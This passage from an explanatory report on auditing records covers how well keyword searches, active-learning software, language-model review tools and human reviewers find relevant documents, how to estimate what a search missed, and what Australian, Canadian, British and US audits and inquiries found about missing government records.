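Larger collections make the problem worse. A single common word in this one could return over 10,000 documents, so searchers added more words to shorten the list, and each addition excluded some relevant documents. Blair and Maron illustrate this with a search for two words. Suppose that the searcher thinks of the first word with probability 0.6 and a relevant document contains it with probability 0.7, and that the figures for the second word are 0.5 and 0.6. The chance that the search finds the document is

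0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.126.

With five words and a probability of 0.7 at every step, the chance drops below 3 per cent. The calculation exaggerates the fall because it treats the probabilities as independent, while related words tend to occur together. It still helps explain why two earlier tests had favoured full-text search, since both used collections of fewer than 760 documents.

Blair and Maron noted that the legal database WESTLAW had begun to add subject terms by hand, which brings back some of the benefits of a catalogue. But they didn't test such an index on the same documents, and they acknowledged that indexers often disagree about which terms to assign.

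### Human readers against software

If people read every document, they wouldn't have to guess which words to search for. The American standards agency NIST made it possible to compare this approach with others through its Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual exercise in which research teams try their search methods on the same material. From 2006, TREC included a Legal Track for lawsuits. In the 2009 exercise, teams received a mock legal complaint and seven requests for documents, and searched 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

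Grossman and Cormack compared human readers with technology-assisted review, in which people judge some of the documents and software uses those judgements to select from the rest. They took five technology-assisted results from two teams, the search company H5 and the University of Waterloo. They compared these with the work of law students and professional review lawyers who had read samples for TREC, calculating how those readers would have done on the whole collection.

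| Subject of the request | Human readers | Recall: human | Recall: assisted | Precision: human | Precision: assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | Law students | 75.6% | 77.8% | 5.0% | 91.2% |
| Deals under an accounting rule | Law students | 79.9% | 67.3% | 26.7% | 88.4% |
| Financial forecasts | Professionals | 25.2% | 86.5% | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| Keeping or destroying documents | Professionals | 36.9% | 76.2% | 25.5% | 84.4% |
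| Football and gambling | Professionals | 79.0% | 76.1% | 89.0% | 90.7% |
| Average | | 59.3% | 76.7% | 31.7% | 84.7% |

The software-assisted teams read on average only 1.9 per cent of the documents. Their advantage in average precision was far too large to be due to chance, but the difference in average recall was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that software can save effort and reduce false hits, and weaker evidence that it finds more of the relevant documents.

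Grossman and Cormack chose these two teams from the eleven because they expected them to make the best case for the software, knowing that they had the top results on these requests. Cormack had also worked on the Waterloo entry. The precision result remained statistically significant after they corrected for choosing among eleven teams. The figures describe what very good teams achieved, and an auditor who buys a review tool may do worse.

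The request about keeping or destroying documents most resembles an auditor's work. Professional readers found little more than a third of the relevant material. One marked an email as irrelevant even though its writer planned to be "shredding 'till 11am".

For this request, H5 wrote many narrow searches, each of which might return only a few documents, and refined them by sampling the results. This method also suits an audit, because the searches can cover many ways of saying the same thing without returning thousands of irrelevant documents.

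### Who decides what is relevant

All of these percentages depend on someone's judgement of which documents are relevant. At TREC, a senior lawyer called the Topic Authority wrote the guidelines for each request. The human readers made the first judgements, which stood unless a team appealed, and the Topic Authority ruled on the appeals.

Grossman and Cormack think that this procedure, on balance, made the human readers look better than they were. Only the teams had a reason to challenge the readers' work, but an appeal succeeded only if the Topic Authority agreed, and any reader's mistake that the teams overlooked counted as correct.

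Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 relevant documents that the readers had missed on two of the requests. They judged that 65 per cent of the misses were plain errors, 31 per cent were misreadings of the guidelines, and only 4 per cent were open to reasonable disagreement. e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012) reports that Grossman and Cormack blame human error, while William Webber and colleagues suggest that relevance is itself fuzzy. Grossman and Cormack's percentages can't settle this dispute because they sorted the 211 documents themselves.

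Measured recall can change a great deal depending on who judges which documents are relevant. Grossman and Cormack reworked figures from a study by Herbert Roitblat and colleagues, in which two professional teams reread 5,000 documents from a merger investigation. The teams agreed on only 28 per cent of the documents that at least one of them marked as relevant. The same work by one team had a recall of 77 per cent when a senior lawyer settled the disagreements, but 49 per cent when measured against the documents the company had originally handed over.

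*Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers rejudged the documents from a 2019 TREC task. They found that their disagreements with the original judgments did not change the ranking of systems, although some models scored substantially worse. An auditor can therefore trust a finding that one method beat another more than a recall figure on its own. She should also write down what counts as relevant before anyone starts reading, and have a second person judge some of the same documents.

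### How continuous active learning works

Waterloo adapted its software from an email spam filter. The general method, continuous active learning, works as follows.

1. A reviewer uses ordinary searches to find some relevant documents, and marks what she reads as relevant or irrelevant.
2. The software learns which features, such as particular words, distinguish the two groups, and gives every unread document a score for how likely it is to be relevant.
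3. The reviewer reads the unread documents with the highest scores and marks them.
4. The software learns from the new marks and scores the remaining documents again.
5. The reviewer repeats steps 3 and 4 until relevant documents become rare among those at the top of the list.

In the second phase of Waterloo's work, reviewers judged about 20 documents a minute. They also occasionally returned to ordinary searches and corrected earlier judgements as they learned more. The four requests took about 118 hours in total across all phases.

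The method partly solves the vocabulary problem. Suppose a message calls an accident "the situation" but mentions the same machine and two engineers as documents the reviewer has already marked as relevant. The software can give the message a high score even though nobody searched for "situation". Once the reviewer marks the message as relevant, the software may also give that word more weight.

A document that has little in common with those already found will stay near the bottom of the list. When relevant documents become rare, the reviewer may have found nearly all of them, or only the ones that resemble her first examples. She can reduce the risk of missing the others by starting from varied examples and by sampling the unread documents at the end.

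More human guidance doesn't always improve a document search. *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) reports that in TREC's 2016 exercise on very high recall, a fully automatic search scored 0.71 at the point where recall and precision are equal. Two searches in which people helped select the documents scored 0.67 and 0.51, though the paper also examines how much other factors confounded the comparison.

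### Language models as reviewers

A language model can judge each document by following a lawyer's written instructions on what counts as relevant, without hundreds of marked examples. *Beyond the Bar*, an early test of GPT-4 in a live legal matter, used the kind of written protocol that lawyers already prepare for human reviewers.

The most closely examined recent test is a comparison published in June 2026 by the American law firm Redgrave, using 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. It compared aiR, a language-model tool from the software company Relativity, with Relativity's active-learning software used with a team of 24 human reviewers. A document counted as relevant only if it bore on compliance with federal rules for marketing and controlled substances. An expert judged a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either result and found 73 relevant.

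Robert Keeling of Redgrave reports on Relativity's website that, measured against the expert, aiR had a recall of 88 per cent and the human team 64 per cent (*Results Are In*). Precision was 29 per cent for aiR and 39 per cent for the team. The aiR review took about 18 hours of a lawyer's time, and the team's review took 1,123 hours.

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and objected that the two figures measure different things. The 88 per cent counts everything aiR selected, while the 64 per cent counts only documents that the active-learning software selected and a human reviewer then accepted. When both tools are compared on the same task, aiR no longer outperforms the active-learning software.

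| What counts as found | Recall: aiR | Recall: active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Redgrave's comparison | 88% | 64% |
| Everything the tool selected | 88% | 97% |
| Only what human reviewers also accepted | 59.5% | 64% |

The 97 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because the software had by then shown the reviewers 34,409 of the 45,004 documents, and an auditor who reads three quarters of a collection can expect to find most of what is in it. A fairer comparison is with a variant of active learning that trains on a sample of only 2,000 human judgements and then scores everything else, which Cormack and Grossman found roughly matched aiR. They have an interest in the result because they proposed continuous active learning in 2014. Redgrave, for its part, has kept its instructions to aiR confidential. Each side's test covers only one case and one set of instructions.

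The table's percentages also imply that the software showed the human reviewers about 71 of the expert's 73 relevant documents, and that the reviewers rejected about two dozen of them. The team's own quality check missed all of these errors. Cameron explains in *Gen AI TAR*, a commentary on the study, that the team sampled the documents it had set aside and calculated a recall of 100 per cent. That check could not detect a relevant document that a reviewer had read and wrongly rejected. The software also used each rejection as a training example, so it learned from the reviewers' mistakes.

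The expert's judgments, which served as the standard, also changed when he saw aiR's reasons. He looked again at 151 documents that he had marked irrelevant and the tool had marked relevant. He changed ten to relevant and, according to Cameron, another six to borderline. He may have corrected real oversights, or the tool's fluent explanations may have persuaded him. Nobody tested whether such explanations would also have led him to reject documents he had marked relevant, and no second expert checked his changes. In an audit, a second person should judge disputed documents without seeing the model's reasons.

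Other recent tests give mixed results.

- In a forthcoming article, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, compared aiR with human coding of 1,600 documents from a real case. Recall was 89 per cent and precision 85 per cent, but results varied with the type of document, and aiR was less reliable at sorting documents by legal issue.
- Models can also write search strings. *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (2025) covers searches of medical literature, and there the average recall of strings written by models was about 15 per cent below that of strings written by people. The gap had been 35 to 60 per cent in an earlier study.
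- *Gavel* (2026) reports a test in which models summarised legal case files. Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall of the important facts fell from 64 per cent on the shortest files to 48 per cent on the longest, while its precision rose slightly. The models left facts out more often than they invented them.

The models in *Gavel* date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But omissions are dangerous for an auditor, because a summary can leave out the one objection to a release even if every sentence in it is true.

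Published tests that cover a company's chat and email together are hard to find. The Enron collection is email, and the opioid archive contains documents gathered for litigation. Chat is probably harder to search, because a tool that classifies each message separately can't identify what "fine by me" refers to. An auditor who uses a search tool on chat should give it whole threads and test it on approvals she has already found.

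### Estimating what a search missed

The random sample of unreturned documents that an auditor reads to check her search is an elusion sample. It lets her estimate her own recall:

elusion rate = relevant documents in the sample ÷ size of the sample

missed documents ≈ elusion rate × number of documents not returned

recall ≈ relevant documents found ÷ (relevant documents found + missed documents)

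In an invented case, a search of 1,000,000 messages returns 20,000, of which 8,000 are relevant, so precision is 40 per cent. The auditor reads a random 1,500 of the remaining 980,000 messages and finds 3 relevant ones. The elusion rate is therefore 0.2 per cent, which implies about 1,960 missed messages and a recall of 8,000 ÷ 9,960, or about 80 per cent.

That figure is very uncertain because it is based on only three messages. The 95 per cent interval for the elusion rate runs from about 0.04 to 0.58 per cent, or from about 400 missed messages to 5,700, so recall could be anywhere from roughly 58 to 95 per cent. If she read 6,000 messages and found 12 relevant ones, the recall estimate would stay at 80 per cent and its interval would narrow to about 70 to 89 per cent. Even if a sample of 1,500 messages contained no relevant ones, the search could still have missed nearly 2,000.

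A low elusion rate can also hide poor recall when relevant documents are rare. In the Redgrave study, the human team's elusion rate was 3 per cent, but the team missed more than a third of the relevant documents. An auditor should report the estimated recall and its interval along with the elusion rate.

She should also check the 12,000 messages that her search returned and her readers rejected, because the Redgrave team lost most of its documents at this stage. If a second reader found that 5 per cent of them were relevant, the audit would have lost another 600 messages, and recall for the whole process would fall to about 76 per cent.

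Another method compares two searches. If the first finds *n*₁ relevant documents, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* documents appear in both, the estimated total is

*n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*.

Ecologists use the same formula to estimate animal populations by catching, marking and releasing animals, then catching a second group. Suppose a keyword search finds 400 relevant documents, a read through the committee members' folders finds 300, and 200 appear in both. The second search found half of the documents that the first one found, so the auditor assumes that it found half of all the relevant documents, which gives a total of 600. Together the searches found 500 different documents, so she estimates that they missed about 100.

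The estimate assumes that a document the first search found is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. In practice, some documents are easy for every method to find and others are hard for all of them. If the committee also exchanged 300 relevant messages on a phone app that neither search covered, the true total is 900 and the auditor has missed 400, but her estimate is still 600. Two searches can agree closely and give her false confidence if both miss the same documents.

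The number of documents a reviewer read cannot replace these estimates. Readers cannot tell from OpenAI's figure for WilmerHale's review, for example, how many relevant documents the firm did not see.

### When the answer is in one memo

Recall counts every relevant document equally, but a question about who approved a release may depend on a single message. A search could find 95 per cent of the relevant documents, most of them launch announcements and copies of the same report, and miss the only objection. Even when recall is 80 per cent, the chance of finding a particular memo may be much lower than that if its author wrote cautiously because the subject was awkward. An elusion sample is unlikely to include a missed memo, since a random 1,500 of the 980,000 messages in the example would include any given memo about once in 650 attempts.

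The experiments also begin with a fixed collection. In Blair and Maron's experiment, one of the paralegals had supervised the choice of documents for the database, and nobody measured what that choice had left out. If a company gives an auditor only 60 per cent of the relevant records, a search with 80 per cent recall finds 48 per cent of all the relevant records. The auditor will report 80 per cent recall unless she learns that some record stores are missing. Neither figure counts approvals that people gave aloud and never wrote down.

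To reconstruct a single decision, an auditor may do better to read a small set of records completely than to search a large one well. For the invented release 11, the auditor could ask for every message that the six people invited to the review sent or received between the review's scheduled start and the release the next morning, and have two people read them separately. The readers could find an approval in this small set whatever words its author used.

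## How often government auditors find records missing

Government audits give some idea of how often records never reach a collection, whereas the search experiments measured what people overlook in a collection they already have. All 45 performance audits that Australia's federal auditor, ANAO, presented to parliament in 2023–24 included findings of deficient records management. A performance audit examines how well an agency runs a programme, rather than whether its accounts are correct. Most of these audits were about matters such as procurement, regulation or grants, so the auditors usually came across the poor records while checking something else.

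### What counts as a finding

ANAO counted any comment about records in an audit report, even one offered only as an "opportunity for improvement". By a stricter measure, 27 of the 45 audits (60 per cent) included a formal recommendation about records. Seven of the eight procurement audits included such a recommendation, compared with one of the four grants audits. These groups are small, but procurement rules tend to require a document at each step, which probably makes a missing one easier to notice.

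A tally like this counts small and serious faults alike. ANAO criticised a national teaching institute for keeping its records on a network drive and documenting changes to project plans inconsistently. At the industry department, ANAO looked at 60 officers who had inspected traders' measuring practices and found that 58 per cent lacked the records legally required as evidence of their appointment. An auditor would have been unable to establish whether about 35 of those officers had authority to act.

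ANAO also chooses what to audit, and may well choose programmes where it expects trouble. The 45 audits are therefore not a random sample of government work, and they are even less reliable as a guide to how often AI developers lose records.

PROV's *Recordkeeping Issues Across Government 2010-2020* gives a lower rate. PROV, the state archive of Victoria, reviewed 354 performance audits by the state's auditor-general and found record-keeping issues or recommendations in 166, or 47 per cent. This doesn't necessarily mean that Victorian agencies keep better files than federal ones. The difference between 47 and 100 per cent could come largely from how the audits were counted, since PROV reviewed another body's reports from a decade, while ANAO classified its own from a single year.

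### Mostly a failure to make the record

ANAO made 41 recommendations about records in those 27 audits, and sorted them by the eight principles of the National Archives' information standard.

| What the principle requires | Share of recommendations |
|---|---|
| Create the necessary information | 44% |
| Govern information systematically | 24% |
| Store and preserve it suitably | 10% |
| Make it available for use and reuse | 10% |
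| Describe it adequately | 5% |
| Save it in appropriate systems | 5% |
| Know how long to keep it | 2% |
| Destroy or transfer it accountably | 0% |

The largest group of recommendations, 44 per cent, concerns creating records. This group probably includes some cases where a record existed but contained too little detail to be useful, because the principle behind this group also requires information to be fit for its purpose. Only about a fifth of the recommendations concern records that staff described badly, saved in the wrong system or made hard to reach, which better search might find.

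### Searches that nobody wrote down

ANAO's *Administration of the Freedom of Information Act 1982 by Selected Entities* (2026) looks more closely at how agencies search their own records. It covers the departments of Prime Minister and Cabinet, Treasury, and Infrastructure. Between them, they had 1,111 requests in 2024 for documents other than the applicant's own personal information, and the auditors tested a representative sample of 576. For 79 per cent of the requests the auditors examined, the departments had not met their own requirements for showing that they had searched reasonably.

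Failure rates varied widely between departments. For 40 per cent of its sampled requests, Infrastructure had not kept the checklist and document schedule that its policy requires. The report gives Treasury's failure rate as 65 per cent in one passage and 73 per cent in another. Prime Minister and Cabinet's was 97 per cent. Weighted by sample size, these rates average roughly 70 per cent. The overall figure of 79 per cent is higher probably because it also counts partly completed search records as failures.

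An undocumented search is a problem even if the search was good. Under Australian law, an agency can refuse a request for a document if it has taken "all reasonable steps" to find the document and is satisfied that it cannot be found or does not exist. If the applicant asks the Information Commissioner to review the refusal, the agency has to prove that it took those steps. Without a search record, a reviewer can't tell which stores the staff searched, which search terms they used, or whether they checked the mailbox of someone who had left. She has only their word that the document does not exist, and their confidence is weak evidence, as the lawyers in Blair and Maron's experiment showed. The next person to look for the document also has to start again.

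The auditors were looking for search records on Prime Minister and Cabinet's prescribed template. An official might have searched thoroughly and described the search in an email instead, so the 97 per cent figure doesn't show that the department's staff searched badly.

An agency measured against its own rules can also improve its result by loosening them. In February 2026 Treasury finalised a freedom-of-information policy that dropped the earlier draft's requirement that staff record their searches. If the auditors repeated their test against the new policy, Treasury could do much better without having improved its searches. An AI developer could loosen its safety framework in the same way. An auditor should note which requirements the organisation has dropped since the last audit, and compare the rest with an outside standard where one exists.

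The records of decisions were better, though still poor. The auditors expected a decision file for 498 of the sampled requests. They found no record of the advice to the decision-maker for 32 per cent of these, no record of the decision for 30 per cent, and no copy of the letter to the applicant for 11 per cent. In 42 cases someone had recorded a decision but not the advice behind it. In another 80, the letter was the only record of a decision. The departments write these letters from templates, so they show the outcome but little of what the decision-maker considered.

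ANAO also traced letters back to the departments' case management systems. In the sample, Infrastructure's system listed 24 refusals on the grounds that documents could not be found or that the request was impractical to process. The auditors found 36 letters giving those grounds, so checking only the system's entries would have missed a third of these refusals.

At Prime Minister and Cabinet, the official records did not support 16 of the 40 refusals of this kind in the case management system. In February 2026 the department produced the supporting records from a group mailbox, where they had been wrongly kept. A rate of missing records therefore depends partly on how long the auditors keep asking, and it can't show how many decisions can never be reconstructed.

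### Two departments that lost track of their files

Australia merged its immigration and customs agencies in 2015, and the merged department later became part of Home Affairs. ANAO's *The Integration of the Department of Immigration and Border Protection* (2018) concluded that the department's record keeping "continues to be poor" and that the department could not assure the government that the claimed benefits had been achieved. The auditors found that the department was falling short of its commitments on extra revenue. The other benefits may have been real, but the department could not demonstrate them.

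Staff turnover made matters worse. *Home Affairs still struggling with record-keeping after executive exodus* (Easton, 2018) reports that almost half of the department's senior executives left between July 2015 and July 2017. When records are badly filed, people rely on memory to find them, and that knowledge is lost when they leave. But turnover can't be the whole explanation, because the audit passage in IDM's *Stuff and nonsense in Border Force record-keeping* traces the problems through various reviews over the previous decade, well before the merger.

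*Managing Public Sector Records*, published by the Victorian Auditor-General's Office (VAGO) in March 2017, examined the state's education department and its Department of Health and Human Services, which also ran child protection. The health department's official records system, TRIM, had reached only 20 per cent of the workforce, according to The Mandarin's *Waiting for TRIM and training, concerns as child protection files get lost*. About 100 million electronic documents were on network drives and in unofficial systems, and nobody could say how many records were in email.

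TRIM listed an estimated 16,800 files as missing. According to the audit extract in IDM's *Victorian records management stuck in the 70s*, 622 of these were child protection files, or 0.2 per cent of the child protection files in the system, and some had been missing since 2004 and 2005. Although the percentage is small, a single file may hold most of what the state knows about a child. The Mandarin noted that poor records had already made evidence irretrievable in earlier investigations of child sexual abuse.

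The department could count the 622 missing files only because someone had registered each one before it disappeared. It had no such list for the documents outside TRIM, so it could not have counted the losses there. When an organisation reports no missing records, an auditor should ask how it would notice a loss, because it may keep excellent files or it may have no way of telling when one is gone.

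The following year, OVIC's *DHHS Information Governance Review* (2018) credited the same department with taking first steps towards improvement but warned that none of the recommendations was a "quick fix".

### The same agencies, years later

ANAO has audited record-keeping specifically several times, including in 2003–04, 2006–07, 2011–12 and 2022–23. The 2011–12 audit, *Records Management in the Australian Public Service*, covered Customs, Immigration and Treasury, as well as what the National Archives had done about a recommendation from 2006–07. All three agencies were later criticised. Customs and Immigration became the merged department with poor records in 2018, and Treasury was one of the three departments in the freedom-of-information audit.

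In 2022–23 ANAO also judged information management at the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet only partly effective, and found that an information strategy had been in draft since 2019. In September 2022 the department had dropped records training from its annual mandatory programme and kept it only for new starters. About 445 people joined over roughly the next six months, and 30 staff completed the module. The freedom-of-information requests with almost no search records date from two years later. The lack of training may have contributed, but nobody has shown that it did.

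These audits can't show whether record-keeping is improving or worsening, because ANAO examined different agencies with different tests each time. An agency can also keep good records in one area and poor ones in another. Treasury was one of only three agencies out of 14 to score at least 4 out of 5 for the records behind its 2023–24 performance reports, according to ANAO, while its freedom-of-information staff were failing to document most of their searches. An AI developer could likewise keep excellent financial records and very poor ones for model releases.

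Agencies do fix some record-keeping problems. In 2022–23 ANAO found that the Bureau of Meteorology's poor records had contributed to errors in its accounts. Within a year the bureau had identified the records it needed to support the accounts, set rules for keeping them, and given staff templates and instructions. This was a smaller task than reforming a whole department's filing, and the financial auditors returned the next year to check.

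### When agencies report on themselves

The National Archives of Australia surveys agencies every year about how they manage information, and 165 of 170 responded in 2022. Under its evaluation plan, the Archives assumed that the answers were accurate. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) recommended more checking in 2019–20, and the Archives agreed. In its 2022–23 audit, ANAO found that the Archives had made no change, although the Archives' audit committee had accepted the recommendation as closed. The Archives still relied mainly on a sign-off from each agency's head. It had allowed six agencies to submit answers without one, three of them in 2019, and it had no records about those three approvals.

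A contractor also checked for implausible answers, but queried an agency's reported volume of records only if it had risen by more than 1,000 per cent or fallen by more than 95 per cent. The contractor therefore did not query the 89 per cent fall that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reported between 2020 and 2022. Nearly half of all responding agencies reported a rise or fall of at least 50 per cent.

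ANAO compared the survey answers with the evidence at two agencies and found errors at both. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's answers were largely accurate, with three mistakes. The Australian National Maritime Museum gave several wrong answers about its governance and risk management, but correctly reported that it had not transferred records to the Archives. It had sent none since it was founded in 1991. More than half of all agencies also admitted that they never or rarely made the transfers the law requires. Agencies may be more candid about this because the Archives knows what it has received. Two agencies are too few to estimate an error rate for the other 163.

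US federal agencies complete a similar exercise for the US National Archives each year, the Records Management Self-Assessment, which produces a score and a risk rating from their answers. These scores aren't comparable with ANAO's audit findings because they rest mainly on what agencies report about their own policies and practices. For the freedom-of-information audit, ANAO opened individual files and looked for particular documents. Prime Minister and Cabinet could give a largely accurate account of its policies in a self-assessment and still lack the prescribed search record for 97 per cent of its sampled requests. Similarly, an AI developer could truthfully report that it has a release-approval policy, but an auditor would still have to look for the record of each approval.

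## Government inquiries that had to rebuild decisions

Audit counts show roughly how often records are missing, but not how a particular decision goes missing from the files or how an investigator reconstructs it. British civil servants keep information on hard drives and central servers, in paper files in lockers and in their heads, according to the UK government's *Better information for better government* (2017). Investigators in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States have had to search for records that were similarly scattered, though their powers to do so differed greatly.

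### Australia's missing Cabinet records

Every 1 January the National Archives of Australia publishes a selection of Cabinet records from about 20 years earlier. The 2024 release covered 2003, when Australia joined the invasion of Iraq. On 18 December 2023 the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which keeps these records, discovered after a media query that it had never transferred 78 of the 2003 records to the Archives. One newspaper suggested either incompetence or a cover-up. The department's head asked Dennis Richardson, a retired senior official, to find out what had gone wrong with the transfer in 2020 and to confirm that the Archives now had everything. His report is the *Review of the transfer of the 2003 Cabinet records* (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, 2024).

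The department kept Cabinet records in different places according to their security classification and had no central register of where they were. The staff responsible for transfers lacked the highest security clearance, so they depended on cleared colleagues who had no training in records and sometimes little interest in them. In 2020, pandemic restrictions delayed a routine check by the intelligence agencies, and staff left a box of records in a secure storage area and forgot about it.

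The department sent 77 records to the Archives on 31 December 2023. On 4 January Richardson's team inspected the storage areas and found four more 2003 records in a sealed envelope inside a security container, in a special room within a restricted area. The next day the department realised that it had left a 78th record off its transfer list. The record was in a safe, apparently set aside for a historian and bundled with papers from other years. Staff also found 30 untransferred notebooks of Cabinet discussions, the oldest from 1978.

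Richardson concluded that suggestions of political interference were "without foundation". He had interviewed six former prime ministers and past heads of the department and the Archives, and none described any political involvement in the transfers. Auditors treat such reassurances as weak evidence. Scott Morrison, prime minister in 2020, said only that he could not recall being involved.

The records themselves are more persuasive evidence against a cover-up. In 2020 the department transferred the security committee's Iraq papers at the "Protected" level but not those classified Secret or above. A lack of cleared staff would explain this, but so would a cover-up, because the most embarrassing papers may also be the most secret. However, a wish to hide the Iraq papers would not explain why 64 of the 77 late records had nothing to do with Iraq, or why the department had not transferred the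 Cabinet records for 2004 to 2007 either.

The Klaxon, an Australian news outlet, questioned the review's independence because Richardson was head of the intelligence agency ASIO in 2003, and its head was among the few officials involved in Cabinet's security committee. The department under review had also appointed him and supplied his staff. Richardson was satisfied from interviews and inspections that the 2003 set was complete, but his report does not describe a check against a full list of the records created that year.

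By June 2024 the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet had set up a Cabinet Records Section, trained its Cabinet staff and begun an internal audit, according to its *Update on the independent review into the transfer of 2003 Cabinet records* (2024). It also had a central register on an old computer system that it planned to replace that September. Updating the rules on which Cabinet records to keep and transfer was slower. The rules dated from 1988 and were meant to last ten years, and the National Archives of Australia had tried to update them five times between 1998 and 2017. A replacement was still in draft, according to the Archives' *Update on National Archives' response to Richardson Review recommendations* (2024).

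### What ArriveCAN cost, and who chose the contractor

In November 2022 Canada's House of Commons called for an audit of ArriveCAN, an app that collected health information from travellers during the pandemic. Members wanted the audit to cover the project's management, contracts and payments. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Report 1—ArriveCAN* (2024) gives only an estimate of the cost, about 59.5 million Canadian dollars.

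The evidence was in the Canada Border Services Agency's financial system, its contracts and work orders, and the invoices and time sheets its contractors had submitted. For 18 per cent of the invoices they tested, the auditors could not tell whether the expense was for ArriveCAN or another IT project. The agency had approved time sheets that gave no details of the work.

The auditors therefore estimated the cost from the financial system and contract documents, using their judgement where a contract described only general IT work. Agency officials objected that $12.2 million of the total, about a fifth, might be unrelated to the app. The auditors kept it in because the agency had spent it under ArriveCAN work orders and had reported much of it to a parliamentary committee as ArriveCAN spending. If the officials were right about the whole amount, the cost would fall to $47.3 million.

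The auditors had less success with the first contract, which GC Strategies won without competition in April 2020. Officials said they had chosen the company on the basis of its proposal. The auditors found a proposal from another potential contractor but none from GC Strategies, and they could not determine which official had made the final decision. They did find that an executive director had signed the request for the contract, and they pointed out that the signature carried responsibility and accountability. An auditor of a model release could likewise name the person who signed, without claiming to know who made the decision.

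The agency's handling of new versions is even closer to the AI case. It released 177 versions of ArriveCAN between April 2020 and October 2022, counting Android, iPhone and web versions separately. Until February 2022, it had no documented approvals confirming that a new version met the requirements. Of the 25 major releases, 12 had no evidence of user testing, 10 had incomplete results and 3 had complete results. A version launched in June 2022 wrongly told more than 10,000 travellers to quarantine. The auditors cited this as an example of the risk but did not say whether anyone had tested that version, so it doesn't prove that missing records led to the error.

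The agency replied that complete testing documentation had not been feasible in an emergency. It was releasing a version about every five days on average, so its reply is somewhat convincing for full test reports, but much less so for a dated line naming who approved each version. The government had relaxed its rules on competition during the pandemic but still required officials to document their decisions.

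Confusion over roles also contributed. In a statement on the audit, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2024) described an "accountability void" in which the border agency and the public health agency had not settled their responsibilities. Each thought the other was in charge of setting up oversight. The border agency accepted the recommendations, created a board to review contracts, and promised a shorter testing record for use in emergencies. The auditors did not pursue allegations about employees' conduct, to avoid compromising other investigations.

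### WhatsApp messages and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, is a statutory inquiry that can compel people to produce documents. One part examines how ministers and their advisers made decisions between January 2020 and February 2022, including how far WhatsApp messages contributed. The inquiry obtained the formal records without much trouble. By mid-June 2023 the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and Cabinet, had supplied more than 3,000 documents, including Cabinet minutes, without redactions. The informal records were on phones used by the former prime minister Boris Johnson and his adviser Henry Cook, and in Johnson's diaries and 24 notebooks.

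In April 2023 the Cabinet Office handed over redacted message threads involving Cook. It later claimed that about a third of the messages were "unambiguously irrelevant". An inquiry normally can't check such a claim, because it can't read the hidden text. In this case the Cabinet Office also supplied complete copies to show that it had redacted the threads properly, and Hallett compared the two versions. One redacted passage was a discussion between Johnson and his advisers about how the police enforced Covid rules at demonstrations after the murder of Sarah Everard. By then, the Cabinet Office agreed that this passage was relevant.

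Hallett had already ordered the Cabinet Office to produce all the material unredacted. The Cabinet Office went to court, arguing that an order bound to catch irrelevant documents was invalid because an inquiry can only demand relevant ones. In July 2023 two High Court judges rejected the challenge (Dingemans and Garnham, *Cabinet Off v Chair of UK Covid 19 Inquiry*, 2023). They reasoned that an inquiry has to follow leads, so it may make informed but speculative requests that bring in some irrelevant material.

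The judges also explained how to settle a dispute over a particular document. The holder can object that it is irrelevant, and the chair can then require a copy to decide whether it is. If she agrees, she must return it. If she disagrees, the holder can still refuse and have the High Court decide, but risks prosecution and up to 51 weeks in prison.

The Cabinet Office said it would not appeal, according to Mondaq. Aamer Anwar's *Cabinet Office lose judicial review against Covid Inquiry request for disclosure* (2023) reports that Hallett gave the Cabinet Office until 10 July to comply or to object to particular documents. Ten months earlier, the inquiry had first warned it that WhatsApp messages were likely to be wanted. The court ruling could not recover messages that no longer existed, and in December 2023 Johnson told the inquiry that he did not know exactly why his old phone no longer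 held messages from the first months of the pandemic.

### Email outside the US State Department's systems

In April 2015 the State Department's Inspector General, its independent watchdog, began to examine how the offices of five Secretaries of State, from Madeleine Albright to John Kerry, had preserved their email. The Inspector General's office published its report, *Office of the Secretary* (2016), while Hillary Clinton, one of the five, was running for president.

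Clinton had used a personal account on a private server in her New York home throughout her time as Secretary. Colin Powell had sent work email from a personal account on a laptop he had installed himself. The department had thousands of email files for selected senior officials going back at least to Powell's time, but their format made them almost impossible to review.

In late 2014 the department had asked representatives of four former Secretaries for any official records they still held. Albright's representative replied that she had not used email at all, and Condoleezza Rice's that she had not used a personal account for official business. Powell had kept none of his messages. Clinton returned about 55,000 printed pages, containing roughly 30,000 emails she believed were work-related. As in the British case, the holder of the records had decided which ones were relevant. In July 2016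 FBI director James Comey announced that the bureau's separate investigation had found several thousand more work-related emails, but no evidence that anyone had deleted emails to conceal them.

The Inspector General's team used questionnaires, file searches and dozens of interviews to fill the gaps. Clinton and eight former employees declined to be interviewed. One staff member said they had raised a concern that Clinton's account might contain official records. A director replied that legal staff had approved the system and the matter was closed, according to the passage quoted in IBTimes UK's *US State Department report delivers scathing criticisms of Hillary Clinton's email practices*. The Inspector General found no evidence that legal staff had reviewed or approved the system. Murati described a similar claim of legal approval at OpenAI.

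The Inspector General concluded that Clinton had broken the department's records policy, but also found "longstanding, systemic weaknesses" that predated her, as Bade, Gerstein and Gass reported in *State Dept. watchdog* (2016). A review in an archivists' journal, also titled *Office of the Secretary* (2017), argued that the findings reflected worse on archival practice than on senior management. This argument has some merit, because until 2015 the Secretary's office could comply fully with the department's rules only by printing each important email and filing the paper copy.

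### Five remedies

The British inquiry used compulsory production to win the right to see the messages before anyone ruled on their relevance. This took months, and the method depends on the investigator knowing roughly what to ask for. Most auditors of AI developers have no such power, but they could copy the procedure by agreeing in advance that the auditor decides what is relevant and can look at a disputed document before returning it.

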